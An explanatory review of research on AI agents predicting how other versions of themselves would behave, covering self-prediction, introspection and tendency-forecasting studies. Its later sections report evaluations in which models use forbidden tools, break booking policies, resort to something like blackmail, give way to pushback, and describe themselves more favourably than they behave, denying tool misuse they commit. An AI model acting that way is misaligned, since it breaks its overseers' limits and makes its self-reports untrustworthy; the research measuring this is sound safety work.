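# Counterfactual self-simulation in AI agents

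## What it means for an agent to simulate other versions of itself

Counterfactual self-simulation is a procedure by which an AI agent works out how a different version of itself would behave, and uses the answer to decide what to do or how to change. For example, a coding agent might fix bugs by editing a project's files and submitting a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The agent can choose whether to adopt a rule to run the project's full test suite, a collection of automatic checks, before it submits anything. The tests may expose a mistake in the patch, but running them takes computing time, and a misleading failure can lead the agent to change code that was already correct. To decide whether to adopt the rule, the agent needs to know how well it would do with it, but it has only ever worked without it.

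Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, use "counterfactual self-simulation" for simulating versions of an agent that differ in what they know, such as one that makes the same decision without knowing the applicant's race. Versions can also differ in their settings, code or training. The same reasoning applies to these versions, but the methods for finding out what they would do don't transfer as easily.

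### Models, agents and versions

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. One prompt can therefore yield different answers, and a claim about what a model "would do" is a claim about probabilities. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions to more than a trillion numbers that training adjusts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), training starts with predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Finetuning later trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In ordinary use the weights no longer change, and whatever the model learns during a task is held in its context, the text it is currently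 working from.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone wraps it in a program that builds its prompts, runs the tools it calls and feeds the results back to it, for one step or hundreds. One complete run on a task is called a rollout.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is everything around them: instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Together these determine the agent's policy, π(a | x), which is the probability that it takes action a after seeing x. Ren and colleagues leave temporary context out of the pair because the agent usually discards it when the task ends. A self-simulation has to include that context, because two agents with the same weights can decide differently if only one of them has read an applicant's name.

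A version of an agent is the policy that its weights, context and settings together produce. Settings are whatever an operator or the agent can change without retraining, such as the randomness of sampling (its "temperature"), the amount of reasoning allowed, the tools, or a rule to run tests first. Changing the weights, the context or any setting produces another version. Changes to the surrounding program are quick and easy to undo, as Ren and colleagues point out, while changes to the weights take longer, use more computing and alter the agent's behaviour everywhere.

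### From a proposed change to a decision

The procedure has four steps. The agent specifies a change to itself, obtains the behaviour of the changed version, scores that behaviour on the same scale as its own, and then acts on the comparison or learns from it.

Specifying the change is hard because an instruction may not have its intended effect. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told the model Kimi K2 Thinking not to create test files, but it still created them in 148 of the 488 tasks where it had done so before. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, had the same problem when they tried to make a coding agent stop earlier. Instructing it to submit once the relevant tests passed cut costs by 8.4%, whereas a program that ended the run at the first passing test would have cut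 them by 24 to 31%. "Run the suite before submitting" can therefore mean either adding an instruction to the prompt or adding code that blocks submission until the suite has run.

Yang and colleagues score each rollout with the utility λQ − cost, where Q is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 otherwise, and λ is what a solved task is worth in units of cost. Averaged over many rollouts, this becomes λp − c, where p is the success rate and c is the average cost. They leave λ open and report success and cost separately. But an agent that has to set a switch needs a value for λ, or at least a range.

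In the last step, the agent may flip the switch for one task, keep it flipped, or turn the comparison into training examples and so permanently become a different version.

### Four ways to obtain the other version's behaviour

The way for an agent to simulate another version of itself with the least computation is to make a self-prediction, a statement of what it would do, made without doing it. This takes only a few lines of generated text. The agent draws on a self-model, which is whatever it uses to predict its own behaviour, whether an explicit description or something implicit in its weights. Nothing in the procedure forces the prediction to match the behaviour, so it can be wrong by any amount. Even a correct prediction doesn't show where its accuracy came from. The accuracy may come from privileged access, meaning information about the model's behaviour that the model has and an outside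 observer with the same records lacks, or from general knowledge that any observer could use, such as the fact that running tests tends to help a little.

Running a copy lets an agent observe what another version of itself does instead of guessing. The copy works on the case at hand with an altered context or settings. If the model itself sends the request to a fresh copy that does not see the conversation so far, this is a self-call. If the copy starts from a saved intermediate point of an earlier run and continues differently, it is a fork. The work has to be done several times, because a single random sample is weak evidence about a probability. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and claimed that it returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The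 error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the two parameters were renamed `a` and `b`. An investigation of this kind takes 5 to 15 such edits and costs one to two dollars. For a coding agent, each response would be a whole rollout, and the copy needs a duplicate of the project to work in so that it does not damage the original.

Estimating from past records (called off-policy evaluation when another version produced them) needs no new rollouts if the right records exist. A rule that only ends a run early leaves every earlier command unchanged, so Yang and colleagues could get its results from recorded runs. They needed new runs for a new prompt or a finetuned model, because those changes alter the commands. The test-suite rule would need new runs too, because the test output enters the context and affects what the agent does next. Simple comparisons of logged runs can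 also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that agents ran their own tests 6.45 times per task on the tasks they failed and 4.82 times on those they solved. Difficult tasks may simply lead agents to test more, so this difference doesn't show that testing causes failure.

The remaining option is to build the other version and test it on a whole set of tasks. This gives the most direct evidence about a lasting change and is usually the most expensive method. If the versions differ only in a prompt or a setting, nearly all of the cost is testing. Chen and colleagues spent about $1,600 on 2,000 rollouts, or 80 cents each. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 60% one takes about 356 independent rollouts of each version (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). At 80 cents each, those 712 rollouts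 would cost about $570. Finetuning adds the cost of training.

### Planning, voting and explaining

Ordinary planning varies the action and keeps the agent fixed. The model in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) solves puzzles with three or four boxes by writing out alternative branches, an average of 1.89 per puzzle after reinforcement learning (training by reward). Each branch contains one imagined action, and the same agent would carry it out in every branch. A coding agent is planning in this sense when it considers whether to run the test suite on its current patch. When it considers adopting a rule for when to run the suite, it is simulating a different version of itself, because the rule would change its policy for every future submission, including those in circumstances it cannot yet picture.

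Sampling several answers and taking a vote also keeps the agent fixed. Agentless, a bug-repair system that appears in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), selects among candidate patches by running tests and taking a majority vote. This determines which patch to submit, but not whether another policy would have produced better candidates. Voting can itself be one of the agent's settings, however, and then whether the agent would do better with five samples and a vote is a question about another version of it.

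An explanation accounts for a decision already made, as "the parameter names misled it" does for Gemma's error. "With the names `a` and `b` it would get the range right" is a prediction about a version of Gemma with another context. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help someone predict the effect of such edits. But they decline to treat even their own verified explanations as ground truth, because many are likely to be partly wrong or to miss a cause, whereas anyone can check the effect of an edit by making it. An agent can also predict well without being able to explain anything, and it needs the prediction rather than the explanation to set a switch.

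### The test-suite rule in numbers

Suppose a solved task is worth 40. With the rule off, the coding agent succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 1, so its value is 40 × 0.6 − 1 = 23. The agent predicts that with the rule on, it would succeed 70% of the time at a cost of 3, for a value of 40 × 0.7 − 3 = 25, so it switches the rule on.

If the tests don't help and the rate stays at 60%, the changed version is worth 21, and switching makes the agent worse by 2. Suppose instead that the agent has overstated both rates by 10 points. The true rates are then 50% and 60%, the true values are 19 and 21, and switching is still right. The agent's error about the changed version is the same size in both cases, but in the second it does no harm.

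The reason is plain from the difference between the two values:

D = 40 × (p₁ − p₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

Here p₀ and c₀ are the success rate and cost with the rule off, and p₁ and c₁ are the same quantities with it on. If the agent overstates p₀ by e₀ and p₁ by e₁, its estimate of D is too high by 40 × (e₁ − e₀). Equal errors cancel. In the example the predicted advantage is 2, so switching is a mistake if the agent overstates p₁ by over 5 percentage points more than it overstates p₀. This could plausibly happen, because an agent may know its current success rate from long experience but only imagine the other, which leaves little reason for the two errors to match.

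The errors cancel only if they are the same number of percentage points for both versions. If the agent instead doubled every rate, the true rates would be 30% and 35%, and its two versions would tie at a true value of 11. The cancelling also helps only when the agent compares its own versions. If the agent could pass the bug to a human engineer for a net value of 22, the boaster would keep the task because it forecasts a value of 25, but it should hand the task over because its true value is 21.

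Comparing two versions of an agent on the same rollouts cancels out luck in the same way as bias. Yang and colleagues compared a stopping rule with running to the end on the same recorded rollouts, so an easy task or a lucky first edit counted equally for both. They needed 56 tasks to detect a 2-point change in the success rate. With separate rollouts for each version, they would have needed 1,184 tasks, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark they used.

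Chen and colleagues ran a trial close to the example on those 500 tasks, though their prompt asked for new test files rather than a run of the existing suite. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks with its usual prompt and 359 with the request, gaining 27 and losing 27 others, while its output grew by 19.8%. A higher cost for the same success rate would be the unlucky case, but a thousand rollouts were too few to establish that. The 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from −2.8 to +2.8 points, and if a success is worth 40 and the cost rises from 1 to 1.2, a gain of half a point is enough to offset the increase. Chen and colleagues also ran each condition only once per task, with some differences in software and service provider, so they do not attribute any difference to the prompt alone.

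Two common measures of how good an agent's stated probabilities are, calibration and AUROC, can disagree completely. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a calibrated agent should solve about 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and gives 60% to every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish between tasks. The choice of whether to turn the rule on depends on the average. Suppose the version with the rule on solves 60% of tasks, and the agent gives 71% to each task that version would solve and 69% to each one it would fail. The agent's AUROC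 is 1, but it still puts the value of the rule at 25 instead of 21 and turns it on.

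## Can a language model predict its next answer?

The coding agent has to forecast whole rollouts that may run to dozens of steps. It is much easier to predict a single reply to a given prompt, such as whether a model will continue a number sequence with an even number, or whether an agent's next command will run the tests. Anyone can check such a prediction by giving the model the prompt in a fresh context and reading the reply. If models can't predict single replies, there is little reason to trust their forecasts of anything longer.

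### The cross-prediction test

A model that continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time can predict whether its next number will be even or odd with 80% accuracy by always answering "even". Anyone who has seen enough of its answers can do the same. Some properties of a reply can also be predicted from facts about the world. For example, any competent model can work out that the answer to 9 × 4 has 6 as its second digit.

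The cross-prediction test is meant to remove both of these sources of accuracy. Two models, A and B, receive the same records of A's behaviour, and both predict A's replies to new prompts. If A does better than an equally capable B, this suggests that A has privileged access. The result depends heavily on the choice of B, since A would also look good if B were weak, had seen fewer records, or worked very differently from A.

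### Models trained to predict themselves

Laine and colleagues included self-prediction in their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well at predicting their own outputs to hypothetical prompts. They did much worse, with every model only marginally above chance, when two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well and they had to predict which one they would follow. These results are plain accuracies, so they don't show how the models made their correct predictions.

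Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the cross-prediction test on three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In a typical question, the model has to suppose that someone asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount", and it then has to name the second character of its response. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions are about whether the reply would be an even number or would favour the option that brings in more money. Binder and colleagues always asked for a property of the reply, because a model asked to predict the whole reply can ignore the word "suppose" and just answer. They did not let the models write out any reasoning.

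Without training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then finetuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six other datasets with the same kinds of question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models to predict the same target, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, also below GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage can't come simply from one model being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5 had almost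 no advantage in predicting itself, at 0.8 points.

Training models to predict their own answers also made their predictions better calibrated, even though the training examples recorded only the most likely answer and never its probability. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

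Binder and colleagues tested whether the models had merely memorised a description of their habits. They took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and finetuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about the model's behaviour, but they changed how it behaved on other prompts too. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions therefore shifted with the behaviour, which a memorised description would not do, but not very reliably, since over two fifths of them matched neither.

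The ability also did not extend to several other tasks. The models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Llama predicted whether it would change an answer when the user says "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, but it had no advantage over GPT-4o, which predicted Llama with 76.5%. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how edits to a prompt would change a response. Each model improved, but a model trained on the other's records did just as well. These results are discouraging for coding agents, because predicting whether an agent would give way to a misleading test failure seems more like the "Are you sure?" task than like predicting the second letter of "Fuji".

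### Comparing a model with its near twins

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data, size and design. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, and may predict its own answers better than another model can for that reason alone. Separating similarity from self-knowledge requires comparing the model with one that is nearly identical to it. The 21 open models in their study include several such pairs, for example OLMo-2 models that differ only in the random numbers from which their training started.

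Song and colleagues worked with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that otherwise differ very little. A model's actual preference for sentence S₁ over S₂ is the difference in the log probabilities that it assigns to them:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They then asked the model which sentence was better, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. The corresponding difference between the log probabilities of those answers is a second score, ΔMeta. If model A uses its own probabilities when it answers, its ΔMeta should correlate more strongly with its own ΔDirect than with that of a nearly identical model.

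Song and colleagues used the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative. The correlation between the two scores never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. It tended to be higher for pairs of similar models, but with similarity held constant, it was 0.05 lower for a model paired with itself than for two unrelated models. A second experiment, in which models chose the better of two words to continue a text, gave the same result on Wikipedia articles, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

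This is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues than it first appears. Song and colleagues used models with no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models couldn't predict themselves before training either. Song and colleagues' prompts also asked about English rather than the model's own behaviour. A model can answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" from what it has read about grammar, without consulting its own probabilities. Song and colleagues chose such questions because linguists treat a native speaker's answers to them as introspection, but a model that answers the question as asked has not failed to predict its own behaviour.

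Their objection to the choice of B still stands, however. Binder and colleagues never trained a model very similar to Llama on Llama's records, so nobody knows how much of the 17-point advantage would have remained if they had. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the same weakness. It reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others to predict that behaviour better than explanations by other models do, even when those models are stronger. The advantage appeared in every family tested, including Gemma 3, which has no hidden reasoning. But the other explanations all came from models in different families, so similarity could account for some of the advantage.

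### Self-prediction without finetuning

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for privileged access in models as they come, with no finetuning. They start from a formal definition. Let π be the model's policy, x the text it has been given, and f any function of the two, such as the second word of the reply to x. The model is "f-introspective" if it can directly compute f(π, x) with high accuracy. They distinguish three kinds of f:

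- Short-term: the expected value of some property g of the next K tokens, E[g(x, a₁, …, a_K)], where the tokens a₁ to a_K come from π.
- Long-term: the same expectation as K grows without limit, or in practice becomes large.
- Inverse: the hidden input z that was most likely to produce a given text τ, or arg max over z of π(τ | z, x).

They call all of this policy introspection, as distinct from "mechanistic introspection" of the weights and internal activity, which they do not test. Their definition of policy introspection requires only accuracy. A model that knows the second digit of 9 × 4 would satisfy it, so only the comparison with other models can support a claim of privileged access.

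The benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. In 200 items, the model predicts the K-th word of its reply to a question. In another 196, it predicts the probabilities it would give the two options in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. In 200 more, it sees a text it wrote earlier and picks out, from several paraphrases, the prompt that produced it. In the last 200, it writes ten clues for a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word. The model has to make its predictions without written reasoning, since otherwise it would just draft the reply and look at it.

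Naphade and colleagues give these scores, in per cent:

| Model | K-th word | Dilemmas | Source prompt | Clues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 | 91.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 70.3 | 42.2 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 63.0 | 47.1 | 99.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4 | 65.1 | 42.4 | 96.5 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6 | 68.0 | 42.2 | 91.0 | 65.0 |
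| "Self Introspection" | 54.6 | 68.7 | 39.1 | 94.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.6 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 97.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.3 | 39.1 | 97.4 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.6 | 62.7 | 36.4 | 96.3 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.8 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 95.3 | 61.5 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2 | 54.1 | 36.3 | 94.5 | 55.8 |

No model leads on every task, and the guessing game is too easy to distinguish them. Good clues would help any competent guesser anyway. On the other tasks, a score near 55% on 200 items has a margin of error of about 7 points, so most of the ranking could be due to chance.

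In their main result, Naphade and colleagues compared how well each model predicted itself with how well the other models predicted it on average. Models generally predicted themselves better (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. They do not name the statistical test they used. The other models had no records of the target's behaviour, so the comparison doesn't meet the condition that B should have the information in A's records. It also doesn't control for similarity, because a model that predicted its own answer for every model would show the same advantage.

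Another doubt about the table is that its rows for single models may include predictions about other models, with the row labelled "Self Introspection" giving the average for self-prediction. Naphade and colleagues do not explain that row, and they describe Qwen3 235B as much worse than all the others at predicting itself, although it ranks fourth in the table. On this reading, self-prediction scores above the average of the ten models on the K-th word (54.6% against 52.3%) and the dilemmas (68.7% against 62.5%), but below it on the source prompt (39.1% against 43.4%) and the clues (94.4% against 95.3%).

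The study also has smaller inconsistencies. K ranges from 1 to 10 in the main text but from 1 to 3 in the appendix, which matters because the first word of a reply is far easier to predict than the tenth. The model chooses among five candidate prompts in one place and three in another, so chance accuracy is either 20% or 33%. The study gives a reason to run the cross-prediction test properly on untrained models, but it can't settle whether they have privileged access.

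The most surprising claim, from Naphade and colleagues, is that GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, has access to the outcome of reasoning it hasn't yet done. For each dilemma, they obtained three sets of probabilities from the model: p, its answer after reasoning; p*, its immediate answer; and p′, its immediate prediction of the answer it would reach after reasoning. They measured how far p* and p′ were from p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when q equals p and grows large when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. On average, p′ was much closer to p than p* was.

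But a model could get this result by becoming less confident. Suppose a model gives option A 70% and option B 30% after reasoning, but 95% and 5% when it answers immediately. The divergence is 0.32. Predicting 50% for each option requires no self-knowledge, yet it reduces the divergence to 0.08. Naphade and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which three other models disagreed strongly, and reminding a model that it will reason at length might well make it hedge on such questions. They also don't report any other model's predictions of GPT-5.2's answers, so even if GPT-5.2 is predicting its answers rather than hedging, it could be relying on general knowledge of how people and models reason about dilemmas.

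Naphade and colleagues also examined the internals of a different model, Qwen3-32B. When it had to predict its later conclusion, its attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the text) spread more widely over the dilemma in one late layer. Copying this attention pattern into runs where the model answered immediately reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They suggest that the wider spread amounts to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, this result too can be explained by the model thinking a little harder about the problem, without supposing that it examined itself.

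### Answering first and reading off the result

Binder and colleagues suggest that their results come from a simple mechanism they call self-simulation, in which the model internally produces its answer and then extracts the property it was asked about. For example, a model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would internally produce "Fuji", as it would if it were really answering. Later layers would then take the second letter and output "u".

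This would explain why a finetuned model can predict its new behaviour, since the implicit answer comes from the new weights. The model's probabilities would be calibrated because "cat", "bear" and "bat" are all internally available in roughly the right proportions. It would fail on film reviews because it can't compose a whole review before writing the first word. A near twin that gives the same reply as the original to 90% of prompts can be right about the original up to 90% of the time just by answering for itself, which fits with the importance Song and colleagues attach to similarity.

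In a small experiment, Naphade and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use a randomly assigned word as the first or second word of each reply. The model could then predict that word when asked, though it had not been trained on questions about its own replies. Reading the question probably called up the assigned word, whether the model was answering or predicting its answer.

Implicit answering counts as privileged access because an observer who has only the records can't run the model's weights. Its use is limited, though. Anyone who can run the model can get the true reply with about the same amount of compute, as Binder and colleagues admit. A model can use implicit answering to predict a version of itself with a different prompt, provided the question includes that prompt. But the implicit answer comes from the present weights, so a model predicting a version with different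 weights is in much the same position as GPT-4o predicting Llama. A lightly finetuned version would mostly reply as the present one does, but an agent deciding whether to retrain needs to identify the cases where it wouldn't, and in those cases implicit answering gives the present version's reply. Implicit answering also can't predict far into a rollout. The agent may foresee that its next command will run the test suite, but what it does after that depends on test output that doesn't exist yet. Implicit answering also can't directly estimate how often a model would behave a certain way across many situations, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports weak self-prediction and no privileged access for such frequencies.

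### Predicting oneself and observing oneself

A model that reads off its implicit answer may not represent that the answer is its own. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) illustrate this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* with a model that labels a review as positive. The model relies on its internal states, but nobody would say that it is introspecting on them. Introspection in their strong sense requires the report to come from a state that represents something about another state, for example that the model reached its answer by guessing. Better self-prediction can't show that a model has such a state, because implicit answering produces the same predictions without one.

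Lindsey, of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar line between self-modelling and introspection. He grants that models predict themselves better than others do because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think this demonstrates any awareness of their own processing. To demonstrate such awareness, a model's report must meet four criteria. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must be internal, so that the model isn't merely reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the fact about its state before putting it into words.

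His main experiment changed the model's internal state directly. To get a pattern for a concept, he recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. When the pattern was added at the most effective strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word. In 100 trials without any injection, the production models never reported one. The patterns also didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't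 explain the result.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing prediction. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and even made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no similar effect. The model was apparently checking the word against a trace of what it had been about to say. This is some evidence that the model can access an earlier state, but the question was about a reply it had already given rather than its next one.

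Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable, and he has only indirect evidence for his fourth criterion. Singh and colleagues doubt that the detection reports are specifically about internal states, because in Lindsey's main experiment "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but used a prompt stating that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original design, but they also reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models still failed to distinguish the prompts from injected thoughts when "manipulated text" was available as a third answer.

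An injected concept also pushes a model towards saying the corresponding word. Once Opus 4.1 had detected that something was odd, that push could have led it to name the right concept, which a general sense of oddness doesn't explain by itself. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models' activations, and nobody has reported whether Opus 4.1 would pass their version of the test.

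## Can a language model predict its general tendencies?

Before an agent adopts a lasting rule, it needs to know how often it behaves in a certain way across many situations, such as how often it drops a correct answer because a user objected. A model that could predict any single reply could estimate this by predicting a hundred replies and counting those in which it gives way. When models are instead asked directly how often they would give way, they tend to answer with a number that fits AI assistants in general about as well as it fits them.

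### Measuring a tendency

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar had models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. Five test whether a model gives way to pushback, answers exam questions correctly, picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points, treats applicants differently by age, sex or race, or lies when pressed to. The other four test whether a model working as an agent uses a forbidden tool, breaks an airline's booking policy, hands a customer over to a human, or resorts to something like blackmail. Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They counted each frontier model twice, with reasoning on and off, for a total of twelve entries.

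Each evaluation measures the model's rate of a behavior under several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, such as law or chemistry. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, the user insists on a different option, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. A prediction scores well if it correlates with the measured rates across conditions, so the model has to predict which conditions have higher rates. Predicting the same rate for every condition scores 0. Because correlation ignores the overall level, a model loses nothing if it understates every rate by 20 points.

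Even a perfect predictor can't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain noise. With 20 questions, the measurement of a true 30% rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the highest correlation a predictor could be expected to reach for each model on each evaluation. This ceiling is the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured rates between conditions that is not due to noise. They dropped every case with a reliability below 0.5 (a ceiling below about 0.71), because more than half of the variation would then be noise.

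The researchers chose their prompts using one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the remaining conditions once. Nine of the thirteen expectations held, one held in part, and three failed.

### Taking the self out of the question

With only a description of the situation, a model's predictions of its own rates had an average correlation of +0.04 with its behaviour. Giving the model its measured rates on other conditions raised this to +0.19, and showing it the exact test items raised it to +0.24. These gains could come from self-knowledge or simply from having more to read. To find out which, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same and changed whom the question was about:

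| Information given | The model about itself | The model about "capable AI agents in general" | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. The +0.35 in the last column slightly overstates the case against self-knowledge, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the errors that a single model makes. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers about itself against its own behaviour and against every other model's. With the exact items, the correlation was +0.27 for the model's own behaviour and +0.25 for other models' behaviour, so the answers predicted the model's own behaviour only slightly better.

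The models had no advantage in reading their own records either. Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst, read the same records and reached a correlation of +0.28, compared with +0.19 for the models themselves. Claude might have been better at reading records in general, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The correlations were +0.24 for a model's own record and +0.25 for the others'.

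The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with it at +0.53 without anyone asking the model about itself. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, put its chance of giving way to pushback at 0% for every subject. After it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20, compared with +0.37 for the other models' average. This method requires measuring the other models, so it isn't an easy substitute for asking, but it shows how much of a model's behaviour an observer can predict without knowing anything about that model.

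Running the model predicted its behaviour surprisingly badly, with an average correlation of +0.14. An auxiliary model wrote new scenarios from the description, and the target model's behaviour in them served as the prediction. The correlation was higher on the evaluation that includes blackmail, at +0.56, but fell to +0.27 when the auxiliary model could see the original prompts. The auxiliary model then copied their format, an inbox full of emails, without recreating the pressure that had led to the harmful choice, and running a model reliably predicts its behaviour only in the situations it is put in.

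### What the model might still know

A model can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know with

share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for instance, 56% of the real variation would be specific to the model. The share was about 4% for exam accuracy, since models largely agree on which subjects are hard, and as high as 97% for breaking the airline's policy.

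Failure on the airline evaluation should therefore count for more, and the models did fail there, with a correlation of +0.11 even when given the test items. But this evaluation had only seven held-out conditions, and the model was given only the start of each conversation. It may have failed because it couldn't predict what the customer would say, even if it could predict its own tendencies fairly well.

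With the exact items, a model's answers about itself still correlated weakly with its behaviour after controlling for the other models' behaviour (partial correlation +0.12, 95% interval +0.05 to +0.20). Most of this correlation came from the evaluations of discrimination and pushback. It might reflect self-knowledge, but it might equally reflect some feature of the test items that any careful reader would notice and that the average of the other models doesn't capture.

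An early experiment points to a third possibility, that a model starts answering a question when it reads it, even if it was asked to predict another model's performance. When models predicted how well another, named model would do on exam questions, their predictions fitted their own performance (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Binder and colleagues proposed the same implicit answering for single replies. However, the self-advantage on exam questions had almost vanished on the held-out conditions.

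Larger models were not clearly better at this. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the frontier models' self-reports had a correlation only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', though the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, does not rule out a real improvement. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict from the test items, but it helped them just as much with the question about AI agents in general.

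The scoring leaves out some cases in which a model's self-report was true. GPT-5.5 said it would never use a forbidden tool, and in the held-out conditions it never did. The study dropped it from that evaluation because there was no variation to predict. However, the models that did use forbidden tools had also said they never would, so a model's denial is not evidence of whether it will use them.

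### A bias in the model's favour

Models make more favorable predictions when the question is about "you" than when it is about capable AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, asking about "you" lowered predictions from a description by 15 points and predictions from the exact items by 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, it raised the prediction by 7 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had predicted beforehand that the self-reports would be too low, and they were.

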